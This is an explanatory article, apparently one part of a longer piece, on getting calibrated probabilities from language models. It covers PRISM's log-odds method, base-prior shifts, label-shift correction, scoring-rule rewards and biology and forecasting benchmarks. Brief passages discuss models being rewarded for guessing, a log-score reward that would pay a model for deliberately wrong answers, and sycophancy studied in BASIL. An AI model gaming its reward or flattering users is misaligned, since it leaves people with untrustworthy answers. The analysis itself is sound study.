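2. In a single prompt, ask the language model for the stroke risk of a person described by the background set alone, and of a person described by the background set plus the age of 79.
3. Convert both answers to log-odds and subtract the first from the second.

The contribution of age is the average difference over K random orders. Once every factor has a contribution, the estimate is

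p = sigmoid(φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ),

where φ₀ is the base logit, φ₁ to φₘ are the contributions of the m factors, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

Suppose there are only two factors, age and hypertension, and the model gives these risks:

| Known about the person | Estimated risk | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 1% | −4.60 |
| Age 79 | 5% | −2.94 |
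| Hypertension | 3% | −3.48 |
| Both | 10% | −2.20 |

Age adds 1.65 when it comes first and 1.28 when it comes after hypertension, so its average contribution is about 1.46. Hypertension adds 1.12 when it comes first and 0.75 when it comes after age, for an average of about 0.93. Together they add 2.40, which raises the log-odds from −4.60 to −2.20, or the 10% probability the model gave for both factors.

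If a model always gives the same answer to the same description, the steps from one factor to the next add up to the difference between its logits for the full and empty descriptions. This holds for any order of the factors, so averaging over orders doesn't change the total. If PRISM started from the model's own logit for the empty description, it would return the model's direct estimate. Any other base logit would shift that estimate by a constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so PRISM would not improve such a model's AUROC. Real language models are inconsistent, so PRISM can improve the ranking by averaging out some of the noise, or because a model answers more carefully when it compares two cases side by side.

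For tabular data, Nan and colleagues use a variant that puts many pairs into one prompt. Leaving the missing factors blank can make a model overestimate someone's risk of a disease just because some information is "unknown", so they fill the gaps from a reference instance. For stroke, this is a 40-year-old man with a private-sector job who has never smoked or married and has no hypertension or heart disease. Any factor on which the patient matches him contributes nothing.

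The base logit in this variant is the log-odds of the outcome for the reference person, whose risk may be much lower than the population average. Nan and colleagues estimated it by asking the language model about that person five times and averaging the answers. The averages were 0.1% for stroke, 18.2% for loan default, 35.4% for an income above $50,000 and 41.0% for heart disease.

A factor's contribution can depend on the other factors, even though the contributions are added. On the loan data, an income above $120,000 lowered the log-odds of default by an average of 0.65 for people borrowing over $30,000 and 0.26 for those borrowing under $10,000. The base logit is the same for everyone in a data set.

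### PRISM's test results

The main test used four datasets, covering census income, heart disease, stroke and loan default. Nan and colleagues drew 300 cases from each, half positive and half negative, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. They averaged each contribution over ten background sets. The table compares the resulting AUROC with the AUROC of probabilities the model gave when asked directly, using either one answer or the average of ten.

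| Data set and model | Asked once | Average of ten | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.795 | 0.816 | 0.851 |
| Heart disease, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.816 |
| Stroke, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| Loan default, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.636 | 0.655 |
| Income, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.855 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| Heart disease, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.812 | 0.815 | 0.844 |
| Stroke, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.826 |
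| Loan default, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.654 |

PRISM ranked the cases best in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gains are small compared with the standard errors of PRISM's scores, which range from 0.020 to 0.031. Only Gemini's gain on loans over the average of ten answers exceeds two standard errors. But the methods ranked the same cases, so the differences between them may be more certain than these errors suggest.

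PRISM also requires far more computation. A stroke case has ten factors, so with ten background sets per factor, the model evaluates 100 pairs. Each case took an average of 93 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini.

PRISM's advantage in AUROC disappeared in a test on hospital discharge notes, where the task was to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days. The test had 200 cases, again half of them positive. PRISM's AUROC was 0.630 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.659 with Gemini, compared with 0.641 and 0.672 for the average of five direct answers. GPT-4.1-mini often gave 0.35 or 0.65 for very different patients. PRISM gave finer values, which raised that model's AUPRC from 0.616 to 0.645 but did not improve the ranking over all pairs.

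### Why a shared change of prior preserves the ranking

In a footnote, Nan and colleagues write that the choice of base logit has no effect on AUROC, AUPRC or F1. The proof is short. Let zᵢ and zⱼ be the log-odds of any two cases, and let c be the change in the base logit. Then

zᵢ + c > zⱼ + c exactly when zᵢ > zⱼ,

and two cases that were tied remain tied. The sigmoid function always rises, so the probabilities come in the same order as the log-odds. AUROC depends only on which case in each pair has the higher estimate, so it stays exactly the same.

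Adding the same constant c to every log-odds leaves the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) unchanged. The cases above any threshold t on the old log-odds are exactly those above t + c on the new log-odds, so precision and recall are the same at both thresholds, and the curve is the same.

The claim about F1 holds only if the threshold moves with the estimates. Nan and colleagues report what they call the best F1, calculated at the threshold that maximizes the share of positives flagged plus the share of negatives not flagged. A shift in the base logit moves that threshold by the same amount and leaves the score unchanged. The highest F1 over all thresholds also stays the same, but F1 at a fixed threshold can change.

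The three measures in PRISM's main results therefore provide no evidence for any particular base logit. The AUROC of 0.814 on stroke would be the same with a base prior of 0.001% or 90%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that AUROC measures how a set of scores would perform after ideal calibration, so it can overstate how reliable the actual scores are in use.

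### Four stroke patients under three base priors

Nan and colleagues give the contributions for four patients in the stroke data. The first, an 82-year-old woman who smokes, gets 1.17 for her age, 1.64 for hypertension, 0.66 for heart disease, 0.85 for smoking and −0.08 for her sex, a total of 4.24. The table shows each patient's total added to each of three base logits.

| Patient | Sum of contributions | Had a stroke | Base prior 0.1% | Base prior 1% | Base prior 4.87% |
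|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 82 | 4.24 | Yes | 0.065 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Woman, 52 | 2.49 | No | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Man, 68 | 4.07 | Yes | 0.055 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Woman, 29 | 0.21 | No | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Mean estimate | | | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Brier score | | | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three priors could easily come up in practice. The paper uses 1% for these patients but elsewhere lists 0.1% as the model's own figure for the reference person. The third, 4.87%, is the share of people in the full data set who had a stroke. The AUROC is the same for all three, but the 82-year-old could be told that her risk was 6.5% with a prior of 0.1%, 41% with 1%, or 78% with 4.87%.

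Raising the base prior from 0.1% to 1% multiplies everyone's odds by about ten. The 29-year-old's estimate also rises about tenfold, but that is only one percentage point, while the 82-year-old's rises by 35 points. An error in the base prior therefore causes the largest percentage-point errors in estimates that would otherwise be mid-range.

At a fixed threshold of 50%, the two lower priors flag no patients, so F1 is 0. The 4.87% prior flags exactly the two patients who had strokes, so F1 is 1.

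The paper presents these four patients as illustrations, and half of them had a stroke. The highest prior, 4.87%, gets the best Brier score here largely because its mean estimate, 49%, is close to the artificial 50% stroke rate in this group. The example shows how strongly the prior affects the estimates, but four selected cases can't show which prior is best for the population.

The base prior matters just as much in PRISM's football example, Manchester City's home match against Tottenham. Asked directly, GPT-5-mini gave City a 65% chance of winning. PRISM gave 44%, and City lost. The five contributions, for squad quality, past meetings, recent form, fitness and outside conditions, add up to −0.24, so the 44% comes from a base logit of 0, a prior of 50%. If the prior for a home win had been 60%, the same contributions would have given 54% and made City the favourite. One result can't show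 which of these figures was better calibrated.

### Changing the share of positives in the test set

Calibration depends on both the base prior used to make predictions and the prevalence in the test set used to evaluate them. Of these two, only prevalence affects AUPRC.

Precision falls when events become rarer, as the earlier example showed, even if the model makes the same predictions for the same kinds of people. PRISM's AUPRC of 0.783 on stroke with GPT-4.1-mini is therefore specific to the balanced test set. AUROC, however, stays the same, apart from sampling error, if the people with and without strokes remain typical of their groups.

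A balanced test set also distorts calibration, so Nan and colleagues reweight the cases when they draw reliability curves. Let π be the prevalence in the population and π̂ the share of positives in the test set. The weight of a case is

π / π̂ if the event happened, and (1 − π) / (1 − π̂) if it did not.

With π̂ = 0.5 and π = 0.0487, each stroke counts as 0.097 of a case and each non-stroke as 1.90 cases. In a bin with 30 strokes and 10 non-strokes, the raw frequency of strokes is 75%, but the weighted frequency is 2.92 / (2.92 + 19.03), or 13%. An estimate of 75% for this bin would look calibrated on the balanced test set but would be far too high for the population.

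Flores and colleagues use the same weights to estimate how accurate a classifier would be at a different prevalence. They adjust the weight of each case to the new prevalence, and also the estimates themselves, since a forecaster who knows the new base rate should use it.

The weights change which of the three priors scores best in the stroke example:

| Base prior | Brier score, four patients counted equally | Brier score, reweighted to 4.87% strokes |
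|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.043 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.024 |
| 4.87% | 0.07 | 0.074 |

The prior that did best now does worst, mainly because it gives a 38% chance of stroke to the 52-year-old woman, who did not have one and now represents a large part of the population. These are still the same four people, so there isn't much support for the 1% prior either. But the comparison shows that a balanced test set can make the wrong prior look better if the analyst doesn't reweight it.

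Nan and colleagues report that PRISM's reweighted curves lie close to the diagonal on income and heart disease, and closer than those of the other methods on stroke and loans. They also emphasize that PRISM's observed frequencies rise steadily from each bin to the next, while those of the other methods sometimes fall. The steady rise is evidence of good ranking, and changing the base logit would not affect it. The bins hold equal numbers of cases, so shifting the base logit leaves the same cases in each bin and only moves the points sideways. Closeness to the diagonal does depend on the base logit. They say that PRISM is well calibrated if the user selects a proper one, but they do not compare sources for it.

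### Correcting a model for a new base rate

Statisticians had a formula for changing the prior long before people asked language models for probabilities. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a model trained on equal numbers of people with and without a disease. The model learns a prior of 50%, so its estimates are too high wherever fewer than half of people have the disease. This mismatch between the rate in the training data and the rate where the model is used is called prior shift or label shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, during which a model trained in normal times gives estimates that are too low.

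The correction for each possible outcome is to multiply its old probability by the ratio of its new prior to its old prior, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With only two outcomes, this is a constant shift in log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(new prior) − logit(old prior).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. In both populations, the log-odds equal the base logit plus the evidence weight. If the evidence has the same weight in both, subtracting the old base logit and adding the new one gives the correct log-odds for the new population. For example, suppose the model trained on balanced data gives a patient an 80% probability of having the disease, and 5% of the people in the new population have it. The patient's old odds are 4:1. The prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:19, so the new odds are 4:19, a probability of about 17%.

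Changing PRISM's base prior from 1% to 4.87% is the same operation as the correction by Saerens and colleagues, except that their correction requires the old prior, which they can get by counting cases in the training data. Nobody can do this for the prior behind a language model's probability for a stroke patient. PRISM doesn't need that prior because it discards the model's starting level and keeps only the differences between the model's estimates.

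Saerens and colleagues also provide a method for estimating the new prior when there are no outcomes to count. It corrects all the estimates using a provisional prior, takes their average as the next prior, and repeats until the prior stops changing. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on two equally common classes of artificial data and applied it to test sets where one class made up 10%. The method's estimate of that share averaged 14.7% over ten runs. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true share. Because the correction shifts all the estimates together, it leaves AUROC unchanged, so the accuracy gain came entirely from moving estimates across a fixed threshold.

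The correction assumes that people with the disease have the same mix of characteristics in both populations, and that the same is true of people without it. This assumption can easily fail. Flores and colleagues describe it as a causal structure in which the condition produces the features, as when an infection causes a fever. When predicting future events, the features often help cause the outcome instead. Age and hypertension help cause strokes, for example, and a town may have more strokes simply because more old people live there.

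Suppose that in each of two towns, people over 70 have a 10% risk and everyone else has a 1% risk. In the first town 20% of people are over 70, so the overall rate is 2.8%. In the second, 60% are over 70 and the rate is 6.4%. A model from the first town that gives a 75-year-old a 10% risk is already right for the second. Applying the correction would raise the estimate to 21%, because it would count the effect of age twice. Whether a difference in base rates justifies a shift therefore depends on why the rates differ and whether the factors in the model already account for it.

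### Why a shift cannot repair the slope

A new base prior can correct only the overall level of the estimates. If the model exaggerates the evidence, the calibration slope is below 1, and adding a constant to the log-odds does not change it. In the earlier example, the model gives half the cases 10% and the other half 90%, but the true frequencies are 25% and 75%. The mean estimate is already correct. Adding 1.10 to the log-odds corrects the lower group but raises the upper group from 90% to 96%, further from the true frequency. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.5 corrects both groups.

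The slope also matters for the correction of Saerens and colleagues, because that correction assumes the old estimates are correct for the old population. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, call this assumption limiting because modern neural networks are not calibrated. They found that Saerens and colleagues' method was very hard to beat once they had calibrated the network appropriately. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibration first.

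*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) gives a practical example with a standard set of small images in ten classes. Shifting the log-probability for each class was not enough, because the model's probabilities were miscalibrated even when the class frequencies had not changed. The researchers also had to rescale the log-probabilities.

These networks are image classifiers and similar models rather than language models that write probabilities, but the same algebra applies to PRISM. If its contributions are twice as large as they should be, the best base logit can make the mean estimate match the base rate, but the high estimates will still be too high and the low ones too low. Multiplying all the log-odds by a positive number also preserves the ranking, so this error would not change AUROC either.

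### Priors that differ between groups

The proof of invariance requires every case to get the same shift. If the prior differs between cases, the ranking can improve or worsen.

Take two groups, A and B, with one positive and one negative case in each:

| Case | Log-odds | After lowering group A by 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| B, positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, negative | −0.5 | −2.7 |
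| B, negative | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Before the change, both positive cases rank above both negative ones, so AUROC is 1. After the change, the positive case in A falls below the negative case in B. One of the four positive-negative pairs is now in the wrong order, so AUROC drops to 0.75. Within each group, the positive case still ranks above the negative one, so AUROC measured separately for A and B is still 1.

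If the groups have different base rates, separate priors can improve the pooled ranking. Suppose each group has 100 people, the event happens to 40 in A and 10 in B, and only each person's group is known. With one shared prior, everyone gets the same probability and AUROC is 0.5. Using each group's own base rate raises it to 0.70, because most pairs that cross the groups are now in the right order. The ranking within each group is still no better than chance. Better group priors can therefore raise pooled AUROC without improving how well the model distinguishes members of the same group.

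Separate priors should reflect only differences that the evidence doesn't already cover. PRISM gives older patients a higher contribution for age, so also giving them a higher base prior would count age twice, much as in the example of the two towns.

### Two methods that use case-specific priors

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, provide a real example of a shift that differs from case to case. They study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily with their users. For tasks such as forecasting how a conversation will end, they ask a model for the probability of an outcome before and after it sees some evidence. They also ask how likely the evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should have reached from its own answers. The model's Bayesian error is the typical distance between that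 probability and the one it gave after seeing the evidence.

The data sets have known outcomes only for the estimates made before the evidence. Atwell and colleagues recalibrate these priors with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. They then pass the correction on to the estimate made after the evidence:

new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (recalibrated prior odds / original prior odds).

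This is the two-outcome formula of Saerens and colleagues, except that each case has its own old and new prior. Suppose recalibration lowers one case's prior from 30% to 20% and raises another's from 60% to 70%. If the model's estimates after the evidence were 70% for the first case and 65% for the second, the corrected estimates are 58% and 74%. The order has reversed, so AUROC could rise or fall, depending on the outcomes.

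In the experiments, Bayesian error increased when the researchers recalibrated only the priors, and decreased when they also scaled the later estimates. It increased because they were comparing answers based on the old priors with a standard based on the new ones. The decrease may not reflect better reasoning. Scaling moves the model's estimate and the Bayesian standard by the same amount in log-odds, so the gap between them stays the same on that scale, but the gap in percentage points can still shrink when both move towards 0 or 1. For example, dividing the odds by nine turns estimates of 50% and 70% into 10% and 21%, which roughly halves the distance. Bayesian error also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so we can't tell from these results whether the scaled estimates matched real outcomes better.

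Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, adjust a measure of uncertainty for how common each label is. Their tasks include sorting news stories by topic. They begin with the entropy of the model's first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it puts everything on one. Their score, apart from a tiny constant that prevents errors at zero, is

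log₁₀(entropy × (1 − prior of the predicted label)²),

where the prior is the label's share of the training examples. A higher score means that the answer is more likely to be wrong. The logarithm turns the multiplication into an addition, so every answer with the same predicted label gets the same shift. Answers with different labels get different shifts, and this can change their order.

Suppose the model predicts one label with a prior of 60% and an entropy of 1.0, and another with a prior of 10% and an entropy of 0.5. By entropy alone, the first answer is more doubtful. After the adjustment, the value inside the logarithm is 0.16 for the first and 0.405 for the second, so the second answer is more doubtful. If all labels were equally common, the adjustment would be the same for every answer and could not affect the ranking.

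Adding the prior raised the average AUROC over six data sets from 0.731 to 0.747 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.710 to 0.749 for Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues also report that average ECE fell from 0.194 to 0.180 for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. About nine-tenths of that fall came from a single data set, where ECE went from 0.205 to 0.125, so it is weak evidence of a general improvement in calibration. All these figures concern whether the model's answer was correct. They show that label-specific priors can improve the ranking of answers by reliability, but they don't measure how well a model ranks people by risk.

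### Clipping, rounding and priors in the prompt

Even a shared shift can affect AUROC if the software then clips or rounds the estimates. With a base prior of 0.01%, all four stroke patients would have estimates below 1%. If a program raised every estimate below 1% to 1%, perhaps to avoid very large log scores, all four would be tied and AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.5.

Rounding does less harm in this example. With a base prior of 0.1%, rounding to whole percentages gives 6%, 1%, 6% and 0%. The only tie is between the two patients who had strokes, and AUROC doesn't compare cases with the same outcome, so it is still 1. In a large data set of rare events, though, rounding would tie many positive cases with negative ones, and shifting the estimates afterwards could not separate them. No finite shift can move an estimate of exactly 0% or 100% either, because its log-odds are infinite.

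The proof also does not apply when the user puts the prior into the prompt, as in the earlier test where researchers told models to use a prior of 0.5. The model then produces a new estimate for each case, and may not shift them all by the same amount in log-odds. It might apply the prior in some cases and ignore it in others, or weigh the evidence differently, so the ranking could improve or get worse. A tester can check by running the same cases with and without the stated prior and subtracting the log-odds. If the difference is the same for every case, the instruction has only changed the base logit. If it varies, the tester needs to measure AUROC again.

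## The case for using the probability the model states

The simplest way to use a language model as a forecaster is to ask for a probability and use it unadjusted. Early research gave this some support. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied whether models can recognize which of their own answers are right. However, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, had worsened the model's calibration. These models are long out of date, and the research concerned confidence in answers rather than the chances of events. But since training can worsen calibration, a different kind of training might improve it, and much of the later work has looked for one.

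### Why one number might be enough

In July 2026 the Bank of Korea raised its interest rate from 2.50%, after holding it there for a long time. Anyone relying on that record would have expected another hold. Wang and colleagues found that models without access to news put the probability of a hold at 60 to 83%. When the models could search, they found a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and accelerating inflation, and every model lowered its estimate to 30% or less.

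A capable model can weigh a record against the details in this way without anyone first deciding which base rate applies. That decision is often hard because the same person belongs to several groups. An 82-year-old woman who smokes belongs to the populations of all adults, women over 80 and smokers, and each has a different stroke rate. A model that has learned from medical texts might start from the rate for the closest group and adjust for whatever that group doesn't capture. It might also avoid double-counting facts that overlap. A correction from outside could reintroduce that error, as in the example of the two towns, where adjusting for the second town's higher base rate counted the effect of age twice. For one-off events, such as the approval of a new kind of drug, there may be no agreed record to correct with.

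Defenders of this approach can attribute the frequent errors in models' stated probabilities to training, since most training doesn't reward honest probabilities. A model trained on many kinds of events, with a suitable reward, could learn to estimate the base rate as well as weigh the details of each case. A hospital or bank could then use the model without supplying known outcomes of its own, which recalibration always requires.

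### Rewarding honest probabilities

Companies usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets a higher average reward than "I don't know", and the confidence the model states has no effect on its reward.

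Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)².

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. By the same algebra as for the Brier score, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

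For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated probability q equals p, the answer's chance of being right, so the model does best by reporting honestly. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states 70% but only 0.40 when it states 100%.

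The log score is also proper, but it fails in this combined reward. If a model gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which earns 0. The proof by Damani and colleagues covers other proper scoring rules only if their penalties are bounded, as the Brier score's are.

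Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so uncertainty was often warranted. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other data sets.

| Reward in training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on the six other data sets |
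|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The ECE of 0.37 equals that of a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain. The Brier penalty removed almost all of this error with little loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, ECE was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with the combined one. Calibration on unfamiliar data also improved, but the average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy is still large. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule to train models to express calibrated confidence.

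Both papers concern a model's confidence in its own answers, which is no guarantee of good probabilities for strokes or elections.

### Training on resolved real-world events

Models can be trained directly on event probabilities using past events, because the outcomes are already known. For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics, companies and other subjects, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They gave their model, Qwen3-32B, only news published before the forecast date, and used a separate model to determine the outcomes from later news.

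The reward was the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. This score is safe here because the model states only a probability and doesn't choose an answer, so it can't increase its reward by being wrong on purpose.

For each question, the model wrote four forecasts, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four. This can reward overconfidence on a single question. If an event with a true probability of 60% happens, a forecast of 95% scores better than one of 60%. Honest forecasts score better only over many questions, so this kind of training needs thousands of questions.

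Turtel and colleagues tested the model on later events, using 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 500 generated questions.

| Model | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, generated | ECE, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.23 | 0.248 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |
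| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |

Training cut ECE by more than half on both sets, and the trained model beat a model seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts didn't reduce ECE, so most of the original error didn't come from random variation between answers. These results are good evidence that training can improve stated probabilities for real events. Turtel and colleagues report no AUROC, so it's unclear how much the ranking improved.

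### EDB-Bio: weighing evidence in biology

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study that measures calibration and ranking separately. It introduces EDB-Bio, a biology benchmark in which each case is a hypothesis that scientists have already tested, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and states the probability that the decisive experiment supported the hypothesis.

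The hypotheses, 96,000 for training and 6,000 for testing, come from three domains: the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Experiments supported half of the hypotheses in each domain.

The table gives the main results, averaged over the three domains. The calibration error is a variant of smooth ECE.

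| Model | Brier | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

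GPT-5.6-Sol from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but both had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. In the Murphy decomposition, Claude's ability to tell hypotheses apart lowered its score by 0.050 from that baseline, but its miscalibration added 0.079. Both models' probabilities were generally too low.

These low probabilities may be defensible. Only about 9% of measurements in the full drug data show a significant effect, and in the gene-dependence data the cells need the gene in only 9.7% of the pairs of genes and cell lines. A low prior would be sensible in both domains, and the standard prompts do not include the fact that half of the test hypotheses are true. The catalogue of genetic links, by contrast, consists mostly of positive findings. Claude's calibration error was 0.33 for drugs and 0.31 for gene dependence,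 but only 0.08 for genetic links. GPT-5.6-Sol's errors were 0.33, 0.27 and 0.18. One would expect this pattern if the models had roughly the right priors for biology but the wrong ones for the benchmark, although Igoe and colleagues don't test that explanation.

Telling the models to assume a prior of 50% improved calibration only modestly, though it should have fixed most of the miscalibration if a wrong prior were the only problem. The instruction also made discrimination worse, so it didn't act as a constant shift in log-odds.

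### What training on EDB-Bio changed

Igoe and colleagues trained three models, all called Ibis0, from Qwen3-30B. Two of them write a probability, one directly and one after reasoning, and their reward was 1 minus the squared error of that probability. The third is a classifier. The researchers replaced its text output with a single number and trained it on the log score.

All three beat the constant forecast in every domain. Training also raised AUROC, from 0.661 for the original model without reasoning to 0.820 for the classifier. This increase is the strongest evidence for the view that training can supply what is missing, because changing a shared prior could not have produced it. Platt scaling, a correction fitted to known outcomes, brought the calibration of GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude close to that of Ibis0 but could not improve how well they ranked events by probability.

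Some test results had appeared as evidence in the training data, including 53% of those on genetic links. Removing them changed the Ibis0 models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorization is unlikely to explain the gains.

The results gave less support to the idea that a trained model needs no outcomes from a new setting. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains at a time, tested it on the third, and compared its improvement over the original model with the improvement from training on all three.

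| Domain left out of training | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 86% | 10% | 0.254 |
| Gene dependence | 64% | 0% | 0.234 |
| Genetic links | 58% | −7% | 0.299 |

Most of the calibration carried over to the new domain, but almost none of the improvement in telling hypotheses apart did. The classifier beat a constant prediction of 50% in only one of the three.

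Even the transfer of calibration may be largely due to the benchmark's design, since Igoe and colleagues point out that every domain has a base rate of 50%. A model that had only learned to keep its estimates centred on 50% would look better calibrated in any such domain. In a new domain where 10% of hypotheses were true, its estimates would be about 40 percentage points too high on average. Testing this properly would require domains with different base rates.

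### Overreaction to new results

To combine a base rate with the details of a case, a model should change its estimate by the right amount for each detail. Igoe and colleagues tested this on 256 hypotheses per domain. They revealed experimental results one at a time, up to 16, and recorded how much each one changed the model's log-odds. They then compared these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, using near-zero changes from similar starting estimates as the baseline.

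A slope summarizes the comparison. Unlike the calibration slope, it concerns changes in the estimates rather than the estimates themselves. A slope of 1 means that the changes are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they are too large. For Qwen3-30B without reasoning, the slope was 0.13. When a new result led that model to multiply its odds by 10, the true odds were only about 1.35 times as high as after a result that barely moved the estimate.

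Every model had a slope below 1. Ibis0 without reasoning came closest, at 0.89, and was the only one whose margin of error included 1. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell between 0.13 and 0.89. The Ibis0 classifier had a slope of only 0.41 despite having the best Brier score and the best ranking, so a model can give good final probabilities and still take steps of the wrong size to reach them.

The slopes probably exaggerate the problem for models that write their probabilities. Each estimate in this test was a single random draw, so slight random variation in a model's answers looks like a reaction to evidence. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so its 0.41 can't come from this kind of noise.

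### Using the probabilities to choose experiments

Calibrated probabilities can also help a scientist decide which experiment to run next. Igoe and colleagues gave several systems a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments with hidden results. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3 and Ibis0 without reasoning each named one experiment as likely to be the most informative. Another system calculated its choice. It used the Ibis0 classifier to estimate the probability of the hypothesis after a supportive and an unsupportive result from each experiment, then chose the experiment that would reduce uncertainty most on average.

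The first experiment chosen by calculation reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits. When models named the experiment, the reduction was at most 0.062 bits, and when it was chosen at random, 0.023 bits. For a hypothesis that starts at 50%, a reduction of 0.155 bits is equivalent to a move to about 73% (or 27%), and 0.062 bits to about 65% (or 35%). Choosing by calculation also took 30 to 40% fewer experiments than choosing at random to reach a given probability for the true conclusion, though it was only slightly better than Claude on this measure.

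The 2.5-fold advantage in the first experiment calls for some caution. The researchers measured uncertainty with Ibis0, the same classifier the winning system used to make its choices, which could easily favour that system. The advantage disappeared in the drug domain, where the best systems were statistically tied. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when it had to name an experiment directly, so the benefit came from combining its probabilities with an explicit calculation. Nobody gave GPT-5.6-Sol or Claude the same calculation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from calibration.

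### Recent forecasts of real events

The biology benchmark has an artificial base rate, so forecasts of real events are a useful check. FABench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, reports calibration separately. Its questions have a forecast date of July 1, 2026. Eight models could search for evidence: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, and five open models (Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.6-35B, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM 5.3).

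GPT-6 Astra had the best Brier score, 0.173. Always forecasting 62%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.236. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.181, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.110, compared with 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra. With 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities may therefore have needed no correction, while Claude Opus 5.5's calibration error is probably too large to be due to chance.

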